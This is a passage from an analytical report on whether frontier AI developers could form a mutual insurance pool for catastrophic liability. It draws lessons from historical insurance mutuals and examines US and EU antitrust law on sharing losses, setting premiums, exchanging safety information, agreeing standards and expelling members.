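The failures of modern private deposit insurers are a warning about mutual ownership. Several US states once allowed savings institutions and other lenders to rely on private insurance funds instead of the federal scheme. *Lessons from the Collapse of Three State-Chartered Private Deposit Insurance Funds* (Todd 1994) lists failures of such funds in eight states, from Mississippi in 1976 to Rhode Island in 1991.

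Ohio's fund failed in 1985, after a run on one institution in Cincinnati spread to others. *The Ohio Banking Crisis*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours free markets, blames a state law that required the members to own the fund. It argues that a fund owned by its members would rarely object to what they did, whereas an independent insurer seeking a profit would have watched them carefully.

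Member ownership cannot be the whole explanation, because Ohio's banks had also supervised each other in the 1850s. Their board could order a bank to reduce its debts and close it if it refused. The fund of the 1980s apparently had very little control over its members. A mutual owned by AI developers could resemble either, depending on what its contract let it do to a member that objected.

### Insurers that pay for failed rivals

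The guaranty funds that inspired Friedman's proposal are a more direct test of billing companies after a rival fails. The funds usually bill the surviving insurers in proportion to their premiums, up to a yearly cap. Insurers that expect these bills might watch each other, but the guarantee could also encourage risk-taking, because it gives customers less reason to avoid a shaky insurer.

States introduced the funds at different times, mostly around the 1970s, so a 1997 study of property and liability insurers by Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith could compare insurers' investments before and after the change. Insurers owned by outside shareholders moved into riskier assets once a fund was in place, but mutual insurers did not. The shareholder-owned companies behaved as if the guarantee were a subsidy for risk, and any monitoring by their rivals was too weak to prevent it.

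Another study from that year, by Elijah Brewer, Thomas Mondschean and Philip Strahan, is more encouraging for Friedman. Some states let surviving life insurers subtract what they pay for failed rivals from their taxes, so taxpayers eventually bear most of the cost. Life insurers held riskier investments in those states than in states where the industry bore the cost itself. Companies that had to bear the cost of each other's failures may have pressed regulators harder to stop reckless rivals.

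The two studies are consistent if guarantees encourage risk-taking, but encourage it less when competitors pay for them than when taxpayers do. A guarantee might encourage less risk-taking in AI, because the victims of a disaster may never have been the developer's customers and so would not have been shopping around for a safer company anyway. The weakness in monitoring is more relevant to AI. Surviving insurers owe money but have no power to inspect a rival's books or shut it down, which is the state regulator's job. Friedman's law would leave AI developers in a similar position, but with no equivalent regulator to complain to.

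### Shipowners and chemical companies

Shipowners' clubs have the powers that guaranty funds lack. They can inspect a ship, demand repairs and refuse cover. But their effect on safety is hard to measure. The clubs turn away some of the most dangerous ships, and classification societies and port inspectors also examine many of the ships they accept, so a lower accident rate among club ships would not show that the clubs had prevented accidents. Better evidence would come from following individual ships before and after a club began inspecting them, or from comparing clubs that tightened their inspection rules in different years. Without such a comparison, the clubs are evidence that competitors can run a strict insurer together, but not that sharing losses has made shipping safer.

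The chemical industry relied on shared reputation to police itself, with almost no money at stake. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public came to distrust chemical companies in general. The main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed members to codes of practice on pollution and safety. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors, and members faced little risk of punishment for ignoring the codes.

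Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in a 2000 study, using the toxic emissions data that companies report to the US government. They found no sign that members were improving faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence that members were improving more slowly. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from looking responsible.

Their study measured pollution, which is a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster, but it casts doubt on the idea that a shared reputation is enough to make rivals police each other. After accidents that frightened the public, nuclear operators and chemical companies each formed a group that promised better behaviour. But the nuclear group also sent inspectors, reported to an insurer and could take its complaints to a regulator with the power to close a plant.

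### What AI developers have in common with the successes

Frontier developers are few, like Indiana's banks. In a group of six, each member bears a large share of a loss and cannot easily go unnoticed. Like nuclear operators, frontier developers also depend on public trust that any one of them could destroy.

But the richest developers would have much less at stake, in proportion to their size, than an Indiana bank did. If a member of the example pool were worth $1 trillion, its maximum bill of $5 billion would be 0.5% of its value, the same percentage that a New York bank could owe in a year. It would have to owe $200 billion to match the 20% exposure in Indiana, while a member worth $25 billion would reach 20% with the $5 billion bill. The comparison is rough, because a bank's capital is not the same as a company's market value. A cap that every member could afford might therefore give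 the largest developers very little financial reason to provide engineers for inspections, even though they have the most to spare.

Developers also have no shared body with the power that Indiana's board had over its members. No such body can enter a frontier developer's offices, inspect its unreleased models and order it to stop using one. A contract could create that power, but a developer could ignore the order and leave the pool unless it needed the cover. Indiana's banks could not operate without the board's approval, and a nuclear operator that lost its NEIL cover would struggle to meet the conditions of its NRC licence. Developing a frontier model in the United States requires no comparable federal licence.

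Competition is perhaps the biggest difference between these industries and AI. Before the Civil War, most states confined each bank to a single location. In the 1980s, US utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer on loan to INPO could write a damning report on Peach Bottom without winning customers for his own company. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same businesses, so each could profit from a harsh report on a rival.

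## Would a mutual pool of AI developers break antitrust law?

AI developers could probably share losses lawfully in the United States, even though they compete with each other. They would take a greater legal risk if they also used the pool to delay new models or to keep out a small rival.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can answer by showing that it also benefits competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit.

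For antitrust violations, courts can fine a company up to $100 million and send individuals to prison for up to ten years. Customers or rivals can sue for three times their losses.

Developers could not avoid section 1 by acting through an insurer they jointly owned. In American Needle (2010), the Supreme Court held that National Football League teams were still making agreements with each other when they licensed their logos through a single company.

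A mutual could do five things that raise different legal questions: share losses, set premiums, exchange safety information, agree on safety standards or delays, and reject applicants or expel members.

### The insurance exemption

In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act applied to insurance, in a case against nearly 200 fire insurers accused of fixing rates in six southern states. Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempts the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law to the extent that state law regulates it. The exemption does not cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation, and state antitrust laws still apply.

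The exemption also covers activities rather than companies, so an insurance licence would not protect everything a mutual did. The Royal Drug case of 1979 shows how narrow the exemption can be. An insurer in Texas let its policyholders buy prescription drugs for $2 each from any pharmacy that joined its scheme, and paid those pharmacies what the drugs had cost them. When other pharmacies sued, the Supreme Court held that these arrangements were not the business of insurance, because they cut the insurer's costs without spreading its policyholders' risk.

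Three years later, in the Pireno case, the Court set out three questions for deciding what the exemption covers:

- Does the practice spread or transfer a policyholder's risk?
- Is it an integral part of the relationship between the insurer and the policyholder?
- Does it involve only companies in the insurance industry?

In Pireno, an insurer asked a committee of chiropractors whether other chiropractors' treatments were necessary and their fees reasonable. The Court held that the antitrust exemption for insurance did not cover this peer review. The review spread no risk, since the patients had already transferred theirs to the insurer, and it involved competing chiropractors from outside the insurance industry. The Court did not decide whether the peer review itself broke antitrust law.

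Under the three questions, an AI mutual would probably have a good claim to the exemption when it shared losses and set premiums, and a weaker one when engineers from one developer inspected another. The mutual could argue that Pireno was different because the chiropractors in that case were not the insurer's policyholders, whereas the inspected developer would be one of the mutual's policyholders. But a court might object that the inspectors worked for a competitor of the developer they inspected.

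State regulation also affects whether the exemption applies. A mutual licensed and supervised by a state would probably qualify, since courts have often accepted fairly light regulation. But developers that simply signed a contract to pay retrospective premiums, with no insurer and no state supervision, would have a much weaker claim to the exemption.

### Sharing losses and setting premiums

Even without the exemption, a court would probably apply the rule of reason to an agreement to share losses. In 1982, the Supreme Court condemned competing doctors for agreeing on maximum fees, but contrasted them with competitors who pool their capital and share the risk of loss, as members of an AI mutual would. The members' best argument is that they would create cover that no outside insurer currently sells.

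An opponent could argue that the sharing formula discourages competition. Suppose each surviving member of the example pool owed a quarter of its yearly revenue after a $25 billion residual loss. If this happened in 5% of years, each member would pay about 1.25% of its revenue on average, so it would have slightly less reason to win customers by cutting prices. The effect is real but small, and the money would go to victims. Members could reduce the effect by basing their shares on risk instead of revenue.

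Setting premiums together looks more like price-fixing, but a premium is the price of the mutual's own product. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that it was not per se illegal for Texaco and Shell to set the price of petrol sold by their joint venture. A mutual could make the same argument about insurance, and could also rely on the McCarran-Ferguson exemption. According to Royal Drug, Congress mainly wanted to protect cooperation on rates, because people widely believed that insurers could not price risks responsibly without it. AI developers would find it even harder than insurers to price their risks alone.

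The members would lose this protection if they agreed on how to charge their customers. If they agreed to add a 1% "safety fee" to their bills to pay for the cover, they would be fixing part of the price of AI services, and a court could treat the agreement as illegal per se.

The mutual would also need to be careful about what data it collected to set premiums. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two appeals about casino hotels that used shared software to recommend room rates. In July 2026, one appeal court revived a case in Atlantic City, where the hotels had allegedly supplied current, non-public data on prices and occupancy. A year earlier, another court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case in Las Vegas. To measure its members' size with less antitrust risk, a mutual could collect only last year's total revenue rather than the current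 prices of particular models.

### Exchanging safety information

US enforcers are most comfortable with exchanges of technical warnings. In 2014 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to violate that law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful template for sharing incident reports, defensive techniques and information about weaknesses in AI models. It says that discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of development carries much more antitrust risk.

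For example, A could tell the other members about a prompt that made its model ignore safety instructions. They could test their own models against it without learning much about A's business. If A also told them that its next model would be ready in March, they might postpone price cuts or bring forward their own launches.

Unfortunately, the mutual might need both kinds of information. An insurer pricing A's cover would want to know how capable the next model was, when customers would get it and what agents could do with it. The mutual's permanent inspectors could keep the commercial details to themselves and pass on only the warnings.

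Combining the members' data would not always conceal a particular company's figures. For many years the US agencies told health-care providers that they would rarely challenge a survey of prices or wages if an outside organisation collected the data, the data were at least three months old, and each statistic had at least five contributors, none with more than a quarter of the weight. The agencies withdrew this assurance in 2023. A revenue total for the uneven pool in the earlier example would have failed the old test, since A and B would have contributed 40% and 30% of the total for the five survivors.

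Joint research on safety has firmer legal protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying research venture. If the members notify the DOJ and the FTC within 90 days of forming it, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times that amount.

The Act does not protect exchanges of price or cost information that the research doesn't reasonably require, or most promises to limit other research. It could protect six developers' joint work on a method for detecting deceptive AI agents, but not an agreement to stop training larger models while they worked on it. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the Act as only partial protection for companies that want to coordinate the pace of development.

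### Setting standards and agreeing to wait

Courts usually apply the rule of reason to private safety standards too, because customers often cannot test a product's safety themselves. A bank choosing an AI agent might benefit from knowing which agents had passed a common test. But a company that helps decide what passes can misuse that power against a competitor.

In the early 1970s, the boiler equipment maker McDonnell & Miller faced competition from a smaller company, Hydrolevel, which had a new safety device. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of a committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped obtain a letter from the society casting doubt on the safety of Hydrolevel's design, and his company's salespeople used it to discourage customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had gained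 nothing from the scheme. An AI mutual could face a similar claim if an engineer on loan from A wrote a misleading report about F's model.

Competitors can also control the vote on a standard. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, and they won by four votes. The Supreme Court later refused to protect them from antitrust liability, even though many governments routinely adopted the association's code as law.

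An agreement to delay new models would be harder to defend than a standard, because it directly limits what members sell. In the main precedent, the Professional Engineers case of 1978, an engineers' professional society had banned its members from competing for work on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the argument assumed that competition itself was harmful. Developers that agreed to slow down because competition made AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

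The pool's members might do better by arguing that a particular rule improved competition. If customers cannot tell safe agents from dangerous ones, reckless developers can undercut careful ones, and a reliable test could help careful developers win business. This argument supports a test that each developer can pass as soon as it is ready, but it gives much less support to a promise that no member will release a more capable model before July.

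The mutual could make the test a condition of cover. That condition would be part of its relationship with the policyholder, so it might fall within the insurance exemption. A developer could then release an untested model at its own risk. But if no developer could sell to hospitals or banks without cover, the condition would work much like a ban on untested models. A court would probably consider that effect as well as the policy's wording.

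Cooperation can also make an industry slower to adopt safety measures. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of using a 1955 agreement on pollution-control patents to delay devices that reduced smog. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. The incentives that Trout sees in negligence law could similarly tempt members of an AI mutual to delay safety measures.

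### The dispute over coordinated safety work

Dario Amodei of Anthropic drew public attention to this problem on 12 September 2026, when he called on AI companies to coordinate a slower pace of development. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he wrote that the US government did not need to join the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

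Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, repeated this view three days later. He said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and cited the airline industry as a precedent for such cooperation, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much the companies want to discuss. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes Amodei's waiver as permission to talk about joint limits on the pace of development. In October, Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A coordinated slowdown would go well beyond sharing warnings, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have disagreed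 about the need for a waiver because they had different kinds of cooperation in mind.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he published it, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint also cites a July statement by senior employees of several developers about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

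The plaintiffs will need to show an agreement and a resulting loss. Public statements supporting the same idea may not be enough, since the leaders could have supported coordination without committing their companies to any particular delay. A signed contract between members of a mutual would make an agreement much easier to prove.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to developers asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Supreme Court has long protected companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would harm their competitors. Frontier developers could therefore jointly ask Congress for a compulsory scheme of shared liability like Friedman's. If Congress passed it, making the required payments would not be a private agreement to restrain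 trade.

### What enforcers have said

US officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies might use both to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies seeking both. Stanley Woodward, who was leading the DOJ's antitrust division, said the division would meet with any frontier developer that had a specific concern, and the DOJ was reportedly considering new guidance.

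Two of their predecessors in the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products. The agreement between the two administrations suggests that enforcers would probably accept narrow technical cooperation, but it gives developers much less assurance that they would accept a joint delay.

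No guidance specifically on safety cooperation appears to have followed by early December. In November the DOJ announced a task force on AI enforcement, co-chaired by Woodward, that includes the antitrust division, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The department issued a nine-page memo on 3 December, but its advice is about how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

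US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to copy data. An unnamed source told Bloomberg in September that legislators had added the proposal to an annual defence bill, but Bloomberg thought its chances of passing in 2026 were slim. As described, the exemption would help a mutual circulate incident reports but would not cover premiums, joint delays or expulsions.

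### The planned standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also working on an industry standards body in September. They took the idea from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers.

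The comparison with FINRA leaves out its federal supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The Supreme Court has held that securities regulation can displace antitrust law when the two clearly conflict. Business Today reported that Altman told OpenAI employees that developers would have to create the AI body without relying on the US government to lead. A body without government supervision would not have FINRA's legal protection.

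Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with the three developers, made the "cartel" accusation in a blog post. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting the dominant companies decide who writes them. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, he is concerned that the leading developers are using safety demands to preserve their lead. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse".

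Gomez has a commercial interest in avoiding rules that his larger competitors write, but his argument does not depend on their having bad motives. A test that costs $50 million per model would take 5% of the revenue from a model that earned $1 billion, and 0.1% from one that earned $50 billion. Large developers could sincerely support the test and still benefit from its effect on smaller companies.

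A mutual could turn a voluntary standard into a condition of doing business. This would happen if it refused to cover developers that did not meet a standards body's rules, and customers required developers to have cover. The same few companies could then influence both the standard and the penalty for missing it.

### Refusing or expelling a member

A court would be unlikely to find every expulsion illegal, because members of a mutual have good reason to avoid a partner that hides incidents or refuses inspection.

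The leading case is Northwest Wholesale Stationers, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. About 100 office-supply shops in the north-western United States belonged to a cooperative that bought goods in bulk. The cooperative expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing. The Court held that the expulsion was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. The lack of a hearing did not change the test.

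Pacific could still buy stationery elsewhere, but a developer expelled from an AI mutual might have no other source of cover. If major customers or a new law required that cover, the mutual would control something the developer needed to compete, and there would be a serious risk that a court would apply the per se rule. Compulsory insurance would therefore make expulsion an effective safety penalty, but it would also increase the antitrust risk of expelling a member.

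High entry fees can be an antitrust problem even when a group refuses no one. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers. Most newspapers could join easily, but an applicant that competed with an existing member might have to pay a large sum based on past fees in its city. In New York the sum was more than $1 million. An AI mutual could reasonably ask a new member to match the reserves existing members have built up, but it should not charge more because the applicant competes with them.

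The McCarran-Ferguson exemption might protect an ordinary refusal of cover, but not a boycott. In the Hartford Fire case of 1993, several states accused insurers of working with reinsurers to force changes in standard liability policies, including less cover for pollution. The Supreme Court distinguished an agreement to insist on particular terms from a boycott, in which companies refuse other business to gain leverage. It let the case continue because the states had sufficiently alleged a boycott.

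If the mutual refused to cover F's agent until F fixed its shutdown system, it would be insisting on terms for the cover itself. If members that owned cloud companies also refused to rent F computing power until it accepted those terms, F would have a strong argument that they were boycotting it.

### A surcharge on a small entrant

Suppose a new developer, G, wants to join the example pool, which now charges premiums in advance. Like E in the earlier uneven pool, G has $2 billion in annual revenue and an estimated 2% yearly chance of causing the usual residual loss, so its fair premium is also $500 million. The six existing members each have a seat on the board, which adds a 40% surcharge because G is new. G must therefore pay $700 million a year, or 35% of its revenue.

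The first question is whether the surcharge reflects extra risk. If a disaster costs $25 billion, $700 million is the fair premium for a 2.8% chance of one, so the board would need evidence that the inspectors had underestimated G's risk by 0.8 percentage points. It might have such evidence. For example, G's engineers may never have handled a serious incident, and the mutual may have less information about G's models.

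Suppose instead that an existing member, B, has the same test results as G and equally little experience of incidents, but pays only $500 million. Suppose also that the board approved the surcharge a week after learning that G planned to undercut the other members' prices. These facts would suggest that the board wanted to weaken a competitor.

If the rule of reason applied, G would try to show that the six members made most frontier AI sales and that hospitals and banks would not buy from a developer without the pool's cover. The mutual would answer that an underpriced member could leave the others with a ruinous bill. G could then propose less restrictive ways to protect them:

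- An outside actuary could set every premium without knowing which developer it was for.
- G could pay $500 million and put the other $200 million in escrow until a second inspection.
- G could buy only $5 billion of cover, which would cost $100 million at a 2% risk, though its victims might then receive $20 billion less.

A court might find the first two proposals persuasive because they would protect the members without giving them control over a competitor's costs. Six developers are so different that the actuary would probably recognise each one, but an actuary with no stake in any of them could still set a fairer price than the board.

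The McCarran-Ferguson exemption might block G's federal antitrust claim at the outset. The surcharge is part of an insurance premium, so a state-regulated mutual would have a strong case for the exemption, even if its board had acted from bad motives. The exemption would let honest members set prices together, but it could also protect an unfair price. G could complain to the state insurance regulator or sue under state antitrust law, though neither would necessarily help it quickly.

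If the exemption did not apply, and G had paid the $200 million annual surcharge for two years before winning its case, it could recover $1.2 billion, three times its $400 million loss. G could collect the whole sum from any one of the six members. Under a 1981 Supreme Court decision, that member would have no right under federal antitrust law to make the others contribute. The members could agree beforehand to share such costs, but they would then be insuring each other against the consequences of excluding a rival.

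### How Europe treated the shipowners' clubs

European Union law has a similar basic rule in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Such an agreement is allowed only if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, includes no unnecessary restriction and leaves substantial competition in place. Insurers have no general exemption from this rule.

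The European Commission has looked at the shipowners' clubs three times. In 1985 it granted an antitrust exemption of about ten years to the agreement that limited how clubs could compete for each other's members. When the clubs sought a renewal, the Commission objected to some of their rules, including one that required every shipowner to buy a very high level of cover. The clubs cut the maximum cover from about $18 billion to $4.25 billion and agreed to leave their administrative costs open to competition. The Commission then granted another exemption, which lasted from 1999 to 2009.

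In its 1999 decision, the Commission treated claims sharing more favourably than the limits on competition for members. It accepted that pooling claims does not restrict competition if the competitors need the pool to offer a kind of cover that none could provide alone. An AI mutual could make a strong version of this argument because commercial cover is scarce.

In 2010 the Commission opened another investigation because it was concerned that the clubs' arrangements for sharing claims and buying reinsurance might keep out commercial insurers and other mutuals. It closed the case in 2012 because the evidence had not confirmed those concerns, but it did not formally approve the arrangements.

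The European record does not support Afroze's claim that shipowners' clubs have long enjoyed protection from antitrust law because they are non-profit mutuals that serve the public. The clubs received temporary exemptions with limits, had to change their rules, and later faced a new investigation. The Commission also based its reasoning much more on what shipowners needed than on whether the clubs made a profit.

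Afroze has a better argument in the United States, where a 1920 law protects associations through which authorised marine insurers share risks. But the law covers only marine insurance, so Congress would need to pass a similar one for AI.

The EU once had a more general exemption for insurance pools. Under its last version, a pool that covered a new risk was exempt for three years, whatever its market share. Other pools qualified only if their members had no more than 20% of the market, or 25% for reinsurance pools. The Commission let these rules lapse in 2017, so pools must now assess their own arrangements under Article 101.

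Catastrophic AI liability might have qualified as a new risk, because insurers would need an entirely new product to cover it. But the exemption covered agreements between insurers, and AI developers would have shared risk mainly as policyholders. Three years would also have been a short time to learn about disasters that might happen once in decades.

European law would also be strict about joint delays. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete fully on cleaning diesel emissions, even though they had not fixed car prices. AI developers that agreed not to exceed a minimum safety standard would risk a similar case.

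### Reducing the legal risk

Developers and governments have at least four ways to reduce these risks, and each helps with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would help with | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption passed by Congress | The activities named in the law, including against private lawsuits | Other activities and cases under foreign law |
| Review letter from the DOJ | Uncertainty about whether the department plans to sue | Private, state and foreign lawsuits |
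| Independent managers and information barriers | Leaks of business secrets and biased inspections | Joint delays and unfair membership rules |
| Open membership terms | Claims that members are excluding a rival | Joint delays and exchanges of sensitive information |

Friedman and Afroze both favour an antitrust exemption, though Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would plausibly survive the rule of reason without one. Afroze considers qualified immunity essential because members of the proposed pools would cooperate on prices as well as safety standards. In the United States, the insurance exemption may already cover much of the cooperation on prices. The case for new legislation is stronger for inspections and safety rules, which are more exposed to antitrust challenge under Pireno.

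A broad exemption would also protect bad conduct. If it covered any agreement made "for safety", G might have no federal remedy when the other members used a safety rule to exclude it. Congress could instead protect the sharing of incident reports and inspection results, while leaving joint release dates, customer prices and discriminatory fees open to challenge.

Most antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, although many wanted guidance or quick review letters. One argued that regulators should not weigh safety against harm to competition, because they lack the expertise and the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) may forbid it. The Chamber is a business lobby and gave no full count of the answers, so the panel is useful mainly for its arguments.

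A DOJ review letter would be quicker than a law. The members would describe their plan, and the department would say whether it currently intended to challenge it. In 2014 it gave a favourable answer to CyberPoint, which wanted to run a platform for sharing information on cyber threats. But a letter covers only the plan the members describe, and the DOJ can later change its mind. The California lawsuit also shows that a private plaintiff may sue while officials are still encouraging cooperation.

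State approval could also give a pool antitrust immunity, but only if state officials actively supervised it. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told people who were not dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied the board immunity because the state had not actively supervised it. A state would similarly have to review an AI mutual's important decisions itself, rather than simply hand its authority to a board of developers.

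Independent managers would make each of these remedies more credible, especially if they set premiums as well as running inspections and protecting members' secrets. The developers' representatives could still vote on budgets and general rules. The managers would need secure jobs, because a board that could dismiss them for an unwelcome decision could control their decisions.

Open membership terms would have helped G most directly. The mutual could publish its tests and its method of calculating premiums, apply both to existing members as well, and give rejected applicants a reason and an outside appeal. It could still turn away a developer that refused inspection, and charge riskier developers more. But if G could not afford even the fair premium of $500 million, the mutual would have to leave it uninsured, sell it less cover or ask the safer members to subsidise it.

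## Would developers form such a pool without being required to?

Large companies, including direct rivals, have several times founded their own insurers because they could not buy enough cover, though no law required it. But those insurers mostly paid for losses their members would otherwise have borne themselves. A pool that paid only residual losses would mainly help victims, so AI developers have much less reason to start one voluntarily.

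### Insurers founded by their customers

Sixteen oil companies formed Oil Insurance Limited (OIL) in Bermuda in December 1971. Commercial insurers had been offering less cover for the companies' property, out-of-control wells and pollution, according to HMRC's *Oil Taxation Manual*, a guide for UK tax staff. By 2019 OIL had more than fifty members with over $3 trillion of insured assets, and it offered limits of up to $400 million (Bermuda:Re+ILS, 2019). It has since been renamed Everen (ANSA, 2022).

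To join OIL in 2013, a company needed at least $1 billion of assets, a business mainly in energy, an acceptable ten-year loss record, a strong safety record, and an investment-grade credit rating or some other proof that it could pay, according to Marsh's *A Guide to Oil Insurance Limited (OIL) 2013* (2013). OIL mostly pays for damage to members' own property, and pollution is the main harm to other people that it covers.

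Large American law firms founded the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society (ALAS) in 1979, when malpractice insurance had become expensive and hard to find. The firms compete for clients, yet the mutual has lasted for more than four decades. It employs lawyers who advise members on avoiding claims. Trout cites research on lawyers' mutuals to argue that mutuals tend to prevent losses better than investor-owned insurers. But one law firm's mistake rarely leads clients to sue the others, whereas a fault in one AI model might also exist in rivals' models.

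In the mid-1980s insurers abruptly cut back liability cover for American companies. With help from the broker Marsh & McLennan and the bank J.P. Morgan, 34 companies founded ACE in 1985 to sell liability cover that began above $100 million. The next year another 68 companies founded XL, which filled part of the gap below $100 million. The founders came from many industries, so they were mostly not insuring their closest rivals.

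Customers founded ACE and XL during an insurance shortage, but customer ownership did not last long after the shortage eased. Both companies sold shares to the public in the early 1990s and became ordinary commercial insurers. The shortage of AI cover might ease too. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that a dedicated market would develop for AI as it did for cyber risk, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If developers expect this too, they may prefer to wait for that market rather than form a pool.

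### Paying for past losses

OIL works partly like a lender. It pays a member's claim, then recovers the money from all the members through higher premiums, usually over five years. Its 2004 losses were $1.2 billion, which members had to repay between 2005 and 2009 under their agreement (Insurance Journal's *S&P* (2005)). A member with a 2% share would have paid $24 million, or $4.8 million a year. Premiums fall when losses fall. In 2017 they were $396 million, the lowest since 2002, according to Willis Towers Watson.

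This method would fail if members could leave after a bad year without paying their share of the losses, so a departing member must immediately pay its share of whatever OIL has not yet recovered. Marsh describes this as roughly the premium the member would have paid over the next five years. The member with the 2% share would owe $19.2 million if it left after its first instalment for 2004. The obligation is also joint and several, so members can be liable for what another member fails to pay (Insurance Journal's *OIL Ratings Affirmed* (2002)).

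The hurricanes of 2005 tested these rules. OIL lost $2.8 billion that year and halved its aggregate limit from $1 billion to $500 million, later raising it to $750 million (PropertyCasualty360's *Oil Insurance Ltd Aggregation Limits Increased* (2007)). Nine members, which had owned about 12% of the insured assets, weighted by risk, left on 1 January 2007, according to Insurance Post's *OIL to lose 9 members at 1/1*. Insurance Insider's *OIL leak costs ex-members $200mn* puts the bill for nine departing members at $200 million, or about $22 million each on average.

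World Insurance Report's *The Oil Group of Companies* reports that twelve members planned to leave, nine of them regulated utilities. The utilities could absorb little of the cost of the losses, while most other members had gained from the jump in energy prices after the hurricanes. The exit charge protected OIL's finances but could not keep together members whose interests had diverged.

OIL later made hurricane cover less mutual. By 2013 all members in its main sectors shared the first $300 million of a year's Atlantic hurricane losses, and only those with property in the danger zone shared the rest. For any other event, OIL would pay each member up to $300 million, but no more than $900 million in total. If an earthquake cost five members $300 million each, each would receive $180 million. Even a mutual with dozens of members limits what it pays when many of them suffer losses at once,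 which may be the most important case for AI developers.

AI developers could copy the exit charge. If the five survivors in the example pool were paying a $25 billion loss over five years, a member that left after its first $1 billion instalment would owe the remaining $4 billion at once. However, Marsh says auditors typically make OIL's members record their potential exit charge as a contingent liability (a debt they may have to pay), even if they have no plans to leave. A developer seeking money from investors might not want to report a debt that depended on its rivals' accidents.

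OIL has also become more cautious about promises to pay later. Under an optional plan, a member can buy up to 40% of its limit by repaying that part of its own loss in full over five years. Since 2019, OIL has restricted the plan to members with investment-grade ratings to avoid credit losses. With a $400 million limit, a member would owe at most $160 million per claim under the plan, far less than the $5 billion each member of the example pool might owe.

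Joint ownership also does not guarantee that members can monitor each other. George Hutchings, an OIL executive, writes in *A challenging year* that the mutual used to share details of individual losses with its members but stopped in the early 2000s over antitrust concerns. He says OIL planned to give members anonymous comparisons instead. Keeping such comparisons anonymous would be harder in a pool of six.

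### What would a developer gain?

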